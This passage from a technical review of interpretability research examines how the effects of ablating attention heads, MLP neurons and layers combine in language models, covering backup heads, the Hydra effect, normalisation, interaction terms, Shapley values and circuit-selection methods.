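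More recently, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Fixing the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups provide part of the compensation. These three name movers and eight backups are the eleven heads whose joint ablation had almost twice the effect of their individual ablations added together.

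Ablating a backup head alone has no effect if the head does nothing until another head fails, so this test cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows when the name movers are also ablated, which takes the same four runs as an additivity test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. This compensation also depends on which heads are ablated. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the paper selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by ablating them. Ablating these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of 0.40.

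The backups may not be a separate kind of head. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups also copy names in ordinary text, and that they start doing so in these sentences if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One possible explanation is that each layer refines a running prediction, and that a later head does a job only if the stream still contains a sign that the job has not been done. Rushing and Nanda call this hypothesis speculative and note evidence against it, such as circuits in which heads in different layers have distinct roles.

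### The Hydra effect and erasing MLP layers

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a larger model and called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one whole layer at a time, substituting values from 15 other prompts, and measured how much each later layer supported the model's original top answer.

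In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer support the model's top answer more strongly. The model was trained without dropout, so the effect does not require dropout. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the top answer's score, which the researchers call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A straight line relating a layer's direct effect to the compensation fit best for attention layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response to ablating that layer came from the MLP layers, while other attention layers contributed more when an earlier layer was ablated. A response proportional to the loss would leave joint effects additive. But the line was fitted across different prompts, and McGrath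 and colleagues did not test whether the response to two ablations is the sum of the responses to each.

A toy model illustrates the difference between a backup and an eraser. In both versions of the model, a first component adds x to the output. In one version, the second component is an eraser that subtracts x whenever the first is active, so the output is always zero. In the other, the second component is a backup that adds x only when the first fails, so the output is always x. Ablating the first component doesn't change the output in either version.

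The interaction term I is −x for both an eraser and a backup, so it doesn't distinguish them either. With an eraser, the changes are 0 from ablating the first component, +x from ablating the eraser and 0 from ablating both. With a backup, the corresponding changes are 0, 0 and −x. Ablating the second component alone does distinguish them, because the change is +x for an eraser and 0 for a backup.

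### Why signs matter

In a less extreme example, a head adds 10 to the output, and a later MLP responds by removing 4.

| Run | Head | MLP | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 | −4 | 6 | |
| Head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| MLP ablated | 10 | 0 | 10 | +4 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The single effects, −6 and +4, sum to −2. The joint effect is −6, so the interaction term is −4 and the joint drop is three times the expected drop of 2. Ignoring the signs would give an expected total of 10 and make the joint effect of 6 look sub-additive. Neither "sub-additive" nor "super-additive" fits here, because the single effects have opposite signs.

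The value of −4 means that the MLP removes 4 when the head is intact. Ablating only the head stops this removal, so the drop is 6 instead of 10. In the joint run, the MLP is also ablated, so it cannot respond, and its contribution of −4 is already missing.

The same cancellation can happen inside a set of neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which that layer compensated most. The layer usually raised the correct token's logit, but the neuron that compensated most typically lowered it, and lowered it less after the ablation. Ablating a set that contains both kinds of neuron can therefore have a small effect even if ablating each neuron alone has a large one.

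A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B's last MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensate vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined. Choosing neurons by their average effect over many prompts, as in the negation study, may therefore miss many of the erasers that matter on a particular prompt.

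### Normalisation

Even without any change in a head or neuron, the final normalisation can offset a loss. Removing a component usually reduces the scale factor σ from its original value S to a smaller value S′, which enlarges the remaining contributions. For a component whose output reaches only the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

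Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets about 60% of the loss. The gap between two answers is usually smaller than a single answer's logit, which makes the offset smaller too. If the gap were 4 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, the change would be 0.08 − 0.51 = −0.43.

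Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the ratio exceeded 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale at its original value.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that, across several models, normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The paper also describes the figure as possibly 30% of self-repair, which is a share of a different quantity. The figure is an average of the shares calculated for each token, with negative values set to zero and values above 100% set to 100%. Setting the negative values to zero raises the average, and the paper presents the number only as a rough indication.

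Later studies found a smaller role for normalisation in particular tasks. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scale fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, but they swapped the values of single neurons between true and false statements, which need not shorten it. Their lower figure therefore doesn't contradict the estimate for ordinary text.

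Rescaling also creates interactions by itself. Suppose that before the division the heads contribute 4 to the gap, the neurons 4 and everything else 8. The scale is 2 in the intact run, 1.8 after either ablation and 1.6 after both. The gap falls from 8 to 6.67 after either ablation and to 5 after both, so I is −0.33. If the heads and neurons had contributed only 0.1 each, with the same scales, the gap would rise after either ablation and after both, and I would be +0.1.

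### Does an ablation switch compensation on?

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair after ablating a head varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They concluded that a single explanation was unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues instead argue for a single explanation. They say the compensating components already respond to the ablated component in the intact model, and ablation only reveals that response.

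To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two upstream neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite, and measured how much each downstream neuron or other direction in the weights contributed to the verdict.

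The downstream contributions mostly changed in a straight line as the upstream signal weakened. A component that switches on when the signal disappears would instead stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three steps explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two intermediate steps, depending on the model. Beyond a full reversal of the signal, the response levelled off.

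This evidence comes from one kind of question and from directions chosen because they write words related to truth. In another test, on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed such lines, all with slopes in the compensating direction. A compensating slope alone does not show that a head opposed the answer beforehand. The backups' combined contribution also gives such a slope, although it was already positive, rising from 0.57 to 1.68.

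If all components responded linearly, the effects of two ablations would add even when other components compensated. But in models where two neurons carry the verdict, Ahmad and colleagues report that, at small doses, changing both neurons moved the downstream directions by more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. They suggest that when they fix only one neuron, the other still carries part of the signal.

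Gupta and colleagues show that one form of compensation can run out quickly. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated heads that retrieve the right name and measured the response of other heads that lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. In the intact model, these suppressing heads reduced the logit difference by 0.41. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads shrank that reduction by 0.32, to 0.09. Unless the suppressing heads begin to support the answer, a further drop in suppression can offset at most 0.09 of a second ablation's effect, which favours a super-additive joint effect.

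The same ten-head ablation produced 0.97 logits of repair. The suppressing heads supplied 0.32 of this, other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and the final normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14. When more heads were ablated, the other heads and MLP layers supplied at least twice as much as the suppressing heads.

Compensation was weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than was removed. In the largest, with 12 billion, it restored only about 0.12. The largest model had less suppression for the ablation to remove, and its other heads' responses had a smaller total. Interactions measured in a small model may therefore be a poor predictor of those in a large one.

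### Holding the other components still

An experimenter can measure how much a compensating response matters by preventing it. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.85 logits of direct contribution from the 12-billion-parameter model, the output fell by 0.58. When they also held the main compensating heads at their outputs from the intact run, the output fell by 0.88. Without that second intervention, the other heads' direct contributions had changed by a net of only 0.07, so a small net change can hide responses that strongly affect the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may partly cancel, but have not tested this.

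Restoring components can also make others respond, because the model recomputes everything outside the restored sets. In the negation study, restoring the heads and neurons together often brought back the original answer, "Madrid". If the late MLP layers of Gemma 3-12B work like those in the Chinchilla model, they may lower the score of "Madrid" more after the joint restoration than after either one alone. This would fit the finding that about 91% of the shortfall came from the original answer, but Yoon and colleagues did not measure this effect.

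One could test this by doing all four runs with the final scale and every component outside the two sets fixed at their values from the unmodified negated run. For single-token answers, any remaining shortfall would come from the selected heads and neurons acting directly on one another. If the shortfall disappeared, the components outside the two sets would be responsible, either because they respond to both sets or because they carry signals between them. However, fixing so many components puts the model in an unusual state. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, fixing both the compensating and the suppressing heads made the output fall by 1.02, more than the 0.85 that the ablation had directly removed.

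### A community of heads that copy text

Ablations of larger sets show both positive and negative interactions for one ability. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* scores pairs of components by how closely the directions one writes align with the directions the other reads. An algorithm then uses these scores to group the heads into communities, without running the model. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained the five strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

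The paper tests copying by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model cannot predict the first block because it is random, but it can predict the second by copying. The copying score is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, and it was 12.40 nats for the intact GPT-2 small. Ablating a head replaces the information it gathers through attention with the average of that information, and the results are the percentage of the 12.40 nats lost.

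Ablating the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the copying ability, ablating the other 25 heads destroyed 72.9%, and ablating the whole community destroyed 94.7%. In three of the six models in the table, one or two of the five strongest induction heads lie outside the community. The first column includes only those inside it, so that the two parts always make up the whole. The sums and shortfalls are calculated from the published values.

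| Model | Induction heads (%) | Rest of the community (%) | Sum | Whole community (%) | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 133.7 | 94.7 | 39.0 |
| GPT-2-medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 93.4 | −13.3 |
| GPT-2-large | 1.0 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 108.5 | −5.5 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 164.2 | 101.3 | 62.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 18.5 | 92.1 | 110.6 | 86.2 | 24.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.7 | 96.9 | 132.6 | 97.1 | 35.5 |

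The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence because random sets of the same size destroyed 63.5% to 97.1%. In GPT-2 small, the typical random set destroyed only 2% to 3%.

The joint effect is smaller than the sum in GPT-2 small and larger in GPT-2-medium. Yet *The Communication Map of a Transformer* also states that in GPT-2 small "the whole community destroys far more than its parts sum to". This refers to a different division of the same 30 heads:

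| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8 |
| Head 11 in layer 4 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Remaining heads | 24 | 13.5 |
| Head 11 in layer 4 and the remaining heads | 25 | 72.9 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7 |

Divided into three parts, the community has single effects that sum to 76.2%, or 18.5 points less than the joint effect. Divided into two, it has single effects that sum to 133.7%, or 39.0 points more. The 25 heads outside the induction group account for the reversal. Separately, head 11 in layer 4 and the other 24 heads destroy 1.9% and 13.5%, or 15.4% in total, but together they destroy 72.9%. The three-part result combines this excess of 57.5 points with the two-part shortfall of 39.0:

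57.5 − 39.0 = 18.5

Head 11 in layer 4 attends to the previous token and has the strongest connection of any head in the map to the induction heads, which depend on that information. Ablating it alone does little, perhaps because some of the other 24 heads can replace it. Ablating all 25 would also remove the replacements, which could explain why the joint effect is super-additive. The induction heads would then have nothing to use, so ablating them too would destroy little more, which could explain why the two-part result is sub-additive. The published runs do not identify which heads act as replacements. The figure for the 24 heads is also uncertain evidence that they have a special role, since one of five random sets of the same size destroyed 36.1%.

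The 100% limit accounts for much of the two-part shortfall in GPT-2 small. Once copying has stopped, further ablation can have little effect, although the measure can go slightly above 100% if the repeated block becomes harder to predict than the first. The two separate effects sum to 133.7%, so if the joint effect cannot exceed 100%, it must fall at least 33.7 points short of that sum. This leaves only 5.3 points of the shortfall to explain. In GPT-2-medium, the sum is 80.1%, so the joint effect could exceed the sum and still be below 100%.

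If the shares of copying that survive each ablation multiplied, as in the rule for match rates, ablating the whole community would remove 89.4% of copying in GPT-2 small and 76.6% in GPT-2-medium. The observed values are higher by 5.3 and 16.8 points, so under this rule the difference between observed and predicted values has the same sign in both models. There is no strong reason to prefer this rule when copying is measured as a difference in losses, but the comparison shows that the opposite signs in the table need not reflect opposite mechanisms.

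The measure can also hide small effects. GPT-2-medium copies so well that its average loss on the repeated block is only 0.20 nats. The loss is the same when the correct token has only one competing token and leads it by 1.5 logits. Reducing that lead by 1 raises the loss by 0.27, while reducing it by 2 raises the loss by 0.77, more than twice as much. Part of the excess in GPT-2-medium could therefore arise even if no head compensated for another.

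*The Communication Map of a Transformer* also ablated neurons, but not together with heads. In GPT-2 small, the 1,000 neurons most strongly connected to the five induction heads accounted for 19.5% of the copying, compared with 0.1% for a typical random set of the same size. The induction heads accounted for 60.8%. These effects sum to 80.3%, which is below 100%, so the joint effect could be larger or smaller than the sum. Ablating both sets in one run would test whether the effects add. A result close to 60.8% would suggest that the neurons act mainly through those five heads, while a result well above 80.3% would suggest that they support other heads that can copy in their place.

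## From two sets to many components

A four-run test measures one interaction term, between one set of heads and one set of neurons. With more sets, every group of two or more has its own term. Each added set doubles the number of runs needed to measure them all, so researchers usually measure a few terms and assume the rest are zero. This assumption works better for predicting average effects than for choosing which components to study.

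### Single, pairwise and higher terms

Suppose an experimenter ablates three sets of components, A, B and C, alone and in every combination, and records how much each ablation lowers the log-probability gap. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Ablated | Drop | Calculation | New term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | | 2 |
| B | 2 | | 2 |
| C | 1 | | 1 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 − 2 − 2 | −1 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 − 2 − 1 | 0 |
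| B and C | 3 | 3 − 2 − 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 6 − (2 + 2 + 1) − (−1 + 0 + 0) | +2 |

Each new term is the part of the drop that the terms for smaller groups don't explain. The separate effects sum to 5, and adding the pairwise terms lowers the prediction to 4, but the joint drop is 6, so the three-way term is +2. This term, which testing two sets at a time would not reveal, could arise if some ability survives as long as any one of the three sets is intact.

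Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for any number of components, the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every group of two or more components.

The size of the terms depends on the reference point. In a post on attributing a model's behaviour to interactions, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris write an output as the sum of its average over many input values, the contributions of single inputs, those of pairs, and so on. Their example multiplies two inputs, x and y. Suppose both are 3. If the reference point is zero, changing only one input to 3 leaves the output at 0, so the whole output of 9 is interaction. If instead x and y vary independently around an average of 2, the average output is 4, each input contributes 2, and the interaction is only 1.

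### Too many runs

Measuring every term for n components takes 2ⁿ runs per prompt, or 8 runs for three components and 1,024 for ten. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of all sizes. The 353,280 neurons that Yoon and colleagues ranked in Gemma 3-12B form about 62 billion pairs.

To save compute, MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating a whole group of heads in one run and comparing the result with the sum of the heads' separate effects. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, though this doesn't show which ones. If they agree, the heads may be independent, or their interactions may cancel. In the example above, the joint drop exceeds the sum by only 1 because a pairwise term of −1 partly cancels the three-way term of +2. MacLeod and colleagues warn that researchers who don't measure interactions are assuming they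 are zero.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, condenses all of these terms into one number per component. Imagine ablating A, B and C one after another and noting how much each adds to the drop. A component's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders. Set A adds 2 if it comes first, 1 if it comes second after B, 2 if it comes second after C, and 3 if it comes last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two others, so its value is

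(2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 2.17

Adding A's single term, half of each pairwise term that includes A, and a third of the three-way term gives the same value, 2.17. B's value is also 2.17 and C's is 1.67, and the three values sum to the joint drop of 6.

With many components, experimenters sample the orders of intervention instead of testing them all. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, degrades a model's layers one by one in random orders and averages how much degrading each layer raises the loss. These averages estimate the layers' Shapley values, and the paper uses them to decide how much capacity each layer keeps. If the layers' effects were additive, each Shapley value would equal the effect of degrading that layer alone, and sampling would be unnecessary.

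Another shortcut is to ignore all terms that involve more than two components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does this to choose which attention heads to remove. In the example, the shortcut gives A and B 1.5 each and C 1, which sum to 4 instead of 6. The paper calculates its terms from the entropy of the positions that heads attend to, without ablating anything, so the terms describe how attention patterns are related. This may differ from how the heads' effects on the output combine.

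Researchers have also extended Shapley values to give each pair of components an interaction score. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) show how such scores can mislead in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. In their example, the right answer is 1 if an odd number of three random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A predictor that lacks any one bit can only guess, with an average squared error of ½. Supplying one or two bits doesn't reduce this error, but supplying all three removes it, so the effect belongs to the three bits together.

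Some pair scores are zero in this case, which hides the dependence among the three bits. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average a pair's interaction when the third bit is missing (0) and when it is present (½). Each pair therefore gets a score of magnitude ¼, as if two bits were enough to produce an effect.

Aghilar and colleagues instead report how a component's contribution varies with the state of the others, giving its smallest contribution, its contribution alone and its largest contribution. For the drops in the invented example, these are 1, 2 and 3 for set A. A's Shapley value of 2.17 is close to its separate effect of 2, but does not show that A overlaps with B or that A matters more when B and C are missing. The team measured all 1,024 combinations of ten heads on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The method distinguished redundant backup heads from pairs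 that depend on each other, and it showed that head 6 in layer 9 makes the prediction worse in its least favourable combination.

### Measured interactions

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs of six important heads in a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Pairs of one first-layer head and one head from the main group in the next layer were roughly additive. Some pairs within a layer had a joint effect far smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Zeroing two first-layer heads together lowered the logit difference by 0.73, while their separate effects summed to 2.24.

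The paper interprets this as redundancy, but that explanation is incomplete. The separate effects sum to 2.24, so at least one of them is 1.12 or more, and ablating both heads did less damage than ablating that one alone. If the heads merely duplicated each other's work, ablating the second would leave the damage unchanged or increase it. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so neither can act through the other, and the shortfall must arise later in the network. Perhaps later components depend on the balance between the two heads.

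In GPT-2 small, the interactions are concentrated in a few heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* mapped the pairwise interactions among heads known to take part in name completion, and found a block of strong interactions between the name movers and their backups. Ablating both groups had 4.6 times the effect of ablating the name movers alone.

Tests of three components at a time are rarer. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated internal features of a model trained on biological data. The joint effect averaged 74% of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 59% for groups of three from the same biological pathway. Of 5,000 measured responses to the three-way ablations, 94.1% were sub-additive and only 0.14% super-additive.

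The paper concludes that redundancy increases as more features are ablated, but the three-way interaction term is probably positive. If each feature has an effect of 1 on its own and ablating two together produces 74% of the sum of their effects, each pair has an interaction of −0.52. Three such pairs would reduce the joint effect of all three features from 3 to 1.44, or 48% of the sum, but the measured effect was 59%. Subtracting the overlap of every pair removes the part shared by all three features one time too many, and the three-way term adds it back.

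Tests that combine heads with neurons are also rare. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, only AlphaMed-8B showed a clear shortfall. In the other medical models, the interaction was at most 0.36 in size, which the paper treats as too small to interpret without a replication.

### Three sets of heads in every combination

The best recent evidence for near-additivity concerns heads that copy distracting words. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". Zheng and Shi studied this effect, called contextual entrainment, in Llama 3.1-8B (*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, 2026). Their prompts covered 19 types of relation, such as country and capital, grouped into four families.

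They searched for heads whose ablation moves the model back towards the right answer, using prompts from all relation types, from one family of types or from a single type. For each relation type, they built three sets with no heads in common. The general set came from the search over all types, and the family and type sets contained further heads from the narrower searches. They set these heads' outputs to zero in different combinations and measured the change in the difference between the right answer's logit and the distractor's. All answers were single tokens, so the softmax could not create an interaction.

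An additive regression, with one coefficient for each set, explained 57.2% of the variance in the results. Adding every interaction term raised this to only 57.8%. The corresponding figures were 52.3% and 52.8% in Mistral-7B, and 55.3% and 56.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zheng and Shi conclude that the effects are approximately additive.

The small rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither regression can explain why prompts or relations respond differently to the same ablation. Each makes only eight predictions, one per combination of sets. Even the regression with all interaction terms can explain only the differences between the eight averages, which make up 57.8% of the variance. The additive regression explains 99% of those differences. Zheng and Shi also report a correlation of 0.995 between the two regressions' predictions, but this is the square root of that 99% ratio, so it adds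 no evidence.

The coefficients give a more direct test of additivity. A regression with all interaction terms has one coefficient per combination, so it reproduces the average result for each combination. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, compares these averages, in logits, with the sums of the separate effects and with the additive regression's predictions.

| Sets ablated | Average change | Sum of separate effects | Additive regression |
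|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2.49 | | 2.68 |
| Family | 0.74 | | 0.76 |
| Type | 0.89 | | 0.91 |
| General and family | 3.65 | 3.23 | 3.69 |
| General and type | 3.80 | 3.38 | 3.84 |
| Family and type | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| All three | 5.12 | 4.11 | 4.85 |

Ablating all three sets together has an effect 1.01 logits (25%) larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the negation study, the joint effect in Gemma 3-12B was 24% smaller than the sum. The two departures from additivity are about the same relative size, although the first study's data look nearly additive and the negation study's data look clearly sub-additive.

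The additive regression fits well because each coefficient averages a set's effect over all states of the other two sets, much as a Shapley value does, and so absorbs most of the interactions. For example, the coefficient for the general set is 2.94, while ablating that set alone changes the output by 2.49. One number per set can therefore predict the average results, provided that the number is estimated from joint ablations as well as single ones.

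Zheng and Shi give no uncertainty for the interaction coefficients. As in the negation study, computing the interactions for each prompt would provide it.

The test also does not cover interactions between heads within a set. The top 20 heads from the general search reversed 21% of the distractor's effect, the top 40 reversed 72%, and the top 80 overshot, reversing 146%. Heads 21 to 40 therefore added more than twice as much as the first 20. This could mean that the heads reinforce one another, or that the search did not rank them by their separate effects.

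### Predicting the effect of many ablations

In an earlier study, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) fitted additive models to tens of thousands of components. They ablated random subsets of a network's components and used linear regression to give each component a score. The regression predicts the output after any ablation as a constant plus the scores of the remaining components. They fitted a separate regression for each example, so differences between examples could not worsen the fit as they did in the entrainment study.

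Researchers divided GPT-2's attention and MLP weights into 64,512 components. For each of 1,000 short stories, they used 200,000 runs that each set a random 2.5% of these components to zero. They then predicted the results of new random ablations. The average correlation between predicted and measured outputs was 0.89 when they ablated 1% of the components, 0.85 for 2.5% and 0.83 for 5%. For Phi-2, a larger model, the correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58 on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

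These predictions are good for such a simple model, but they do not show that separate effects add. If they did, summing the effects of ablating each component alone would predict the joint results. Shah and colleagues tested this in image classifiers. In a ResNet-50 with 5% of its components ablated, the sums gave a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.65 for the regression. In a vision transformer, the correlations were 0.65 for the sums and 0.76 for the regression. As in the entrainment study, scores learned from joint ablations predicted joint results better than single effects did.

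A correlation also does not detect errors of scale. If every joint effect were exactly half the sum of the separate effects, the correlation would still be perfect. A random subset of 2.5% of GPT-2's components contains about 1,600 components, mostly unrelated to one another, so strong interactions among a dozen specialised heads would barely affect such a test.

### Choosing components together

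Yan and colleagues argue that linear approximations do not hold in general. In GPT-2 small, they subtracted the sum of the individual effects from the joint effect for every pair among 36 heads in three layers, and for every pair of the model's 12 MLP layers. They found clear deviations from zero in both sets of pairs. Because their measure is a ratio, the positive deviations are weak evidence of interaction.

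Their comparison of selection methods shows more directly what interactions cost in practice. The aim was to find the group of heads whose attention patterns, when replaced by those from a prompt with the opposite pronoun, most reduce a model's gender bias. They compared three methods:

- **Ranking** measures each head alone and takes the strongest.
- **Greedy selection** adds one head at a time, each time choosing the head that helps most alongside those already selected.
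- **Gradient-based selection** gives every head a weight between 0 (normal) and 1 (fully replaced) and adjusts all the weights together. Penalties push the weights towards 0 or 1 and limit the number of heads selected.

The table shows the scores for the best single head and for groups of 10% of the heads (about 14 in GPT-2 small and 38 in GPT-2 medium). WinoGender and WinoBias are sets of test sentences.

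| Model and test | Best single head | Ranking | Greedy | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WinoGender | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| GPT-2 small, WinoBias | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoBias | 0.377 | 0.374 | 0.391 | 0.381 |

Greedy selection always does best, but it beats ranking by only 3% to 9%. In three of the four rows, one head accounts for nearly the whole effect, so better selection can add little. In GPT-2 medium on WinoBias, the 38 heads with the strongest separate effects have a slightly smaller combined effect than the best head alone.

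The differences are much larger in Llama-3.2-1B. On WinoBias, selecting the top 10% of heads by ranking gives a score of 0.279, below the best of 1,000 random groups (0.322), while gradient-based selection reaches 0.752. With 40% of the heads, ranking scores 0.415 and gradient-based selection 2.747. On WinoGender, ranking does better with 10% of the heads, at 0.450 against 0.366, but its score falls as more heads are added.

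Greedy selection is slow because it retests all remaining heads at every step. Choosing 40% of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium takes about 47,000 interventions on the whole dataset, compared with 384 for ranking. On WinoGender this took 357 minutes, against 2.8 for ranking and 1.6 for the gradient-based method. Greedy selection can also fail when several components are interchangeable. If ablating any two of three backups has no effect, adding the first or the second to the selected set brings no measured gain. A gradient-based search can change all three at once, but it may select a group that is not the best.

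### Pooling heads and neurons

Yan and colleagues use "neuron" to mean an entry of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, rather than one of the layer's hidden units. GPT-2 small has 768 such entries per layer. Selecting up to 15% of them by ranking gave a bias score of 141, while gradient-based selection gave 8,655. The second score is 61 times larger, but most of that gap arises because effects multiply on the ratio scale. The logarithms of the two ratios are about 5.0 and 9.1, so gradient-based selection had a little under twice the effect on the log scale.

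When Yan and colleagues put heads and neurons in one pool, their method chose almost only neurons. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 of these neurons and 384 heads, so a random choice would average 64 neurons per head. The neurons' combined effect was also much stronger than the heads'.

They solved this by treating all of a layer's neurons as one component. LLaMA-13B then has 40 MLP blocks and 1,600 heads. On simple arithmetic with variables, such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", a search for ten components selected eight heads and two MLP blocks. In LLaMA-7B, a search for 15 components selected 14 heads and one MLP block.

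Grouping neurons into MLP blocks makes it possible to select heads and MLPs together, but replacing a whole block changes far more of the computation than replacing one head. Grouping also doesn't show which neurons in a block matter. Yoon and colleagues avoided ranking heads against neurons by choosing 5 heads and 256 neurons from separate rankings. This keeps neurons as individual units, but the selected heads and neurons may have overlapping effects. One could instead choose the heads first, then rank neurons by how much they add once those heads are restored.

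### Testing a proposed circuit

A circuit is a group of components that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. Ranking components by their single effects can put several members of the same pathway at the top and leave out a backup that matters only when another component fails.

The ranking also depends on the direction of the intervention. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect both by inserting its value from an altered prompt into a normal run and by restoring its normal value in the altered run. The difference between the two effects is the head's interaction with everything that bypasses it. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. For name completion with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

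Inserting altered values into a normal run underestimates the importance of backup heads. Restoring normal values in an altered run gives near-zero scores to heads that detect repeated words or attend to the previous word, because their contribution depends on other heads that the altered prompt has also disrupted.

A proposed circuit therefore needs tests that ablate several components together. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The result includes the interactions among the excluded components, so the circuit can fail even if each of them has only a small effect when ablated alone. Researchers can also ablate the whole circuit to see whether the rest of the network can replace it, or ablate groups within it to find components that depend on or duplicate each other.

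### Parts that can be ablated in any combination

Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a Goodfire study, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split a model's weight matrices into simpler parts that sum to the original matrices. Each part reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. A second network estimates which parts the model needs at each position in a text. During training, the method requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is fully or partially ablated.

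This is stricter than ablating all of the unneeded parts at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to an answer's score and another subtracts 5. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so both would count as unneeded in a single joint test, although ablating either alone changes the score by 5. Under the stricter rule, both count as needed. The rule requires every individual effect and every interaction among the unneeded parts in the expansion to be close to zero. It doesn't require the effects of the needed parts to add.

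There are too many combinations to test every one, so Braun and colleagues train on random ones and on ones that a gradient search selects to do the most damage. They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The result had about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when they ablated the unneeded parts by random amounts, and to 2.99 when they ablated every part as far as its estimated importance allowed. The original model had reached these losses after about 27% and 9% of its training, respectively.

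The parts are much less robust to the worst combinations. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore have very large joint effects, though Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

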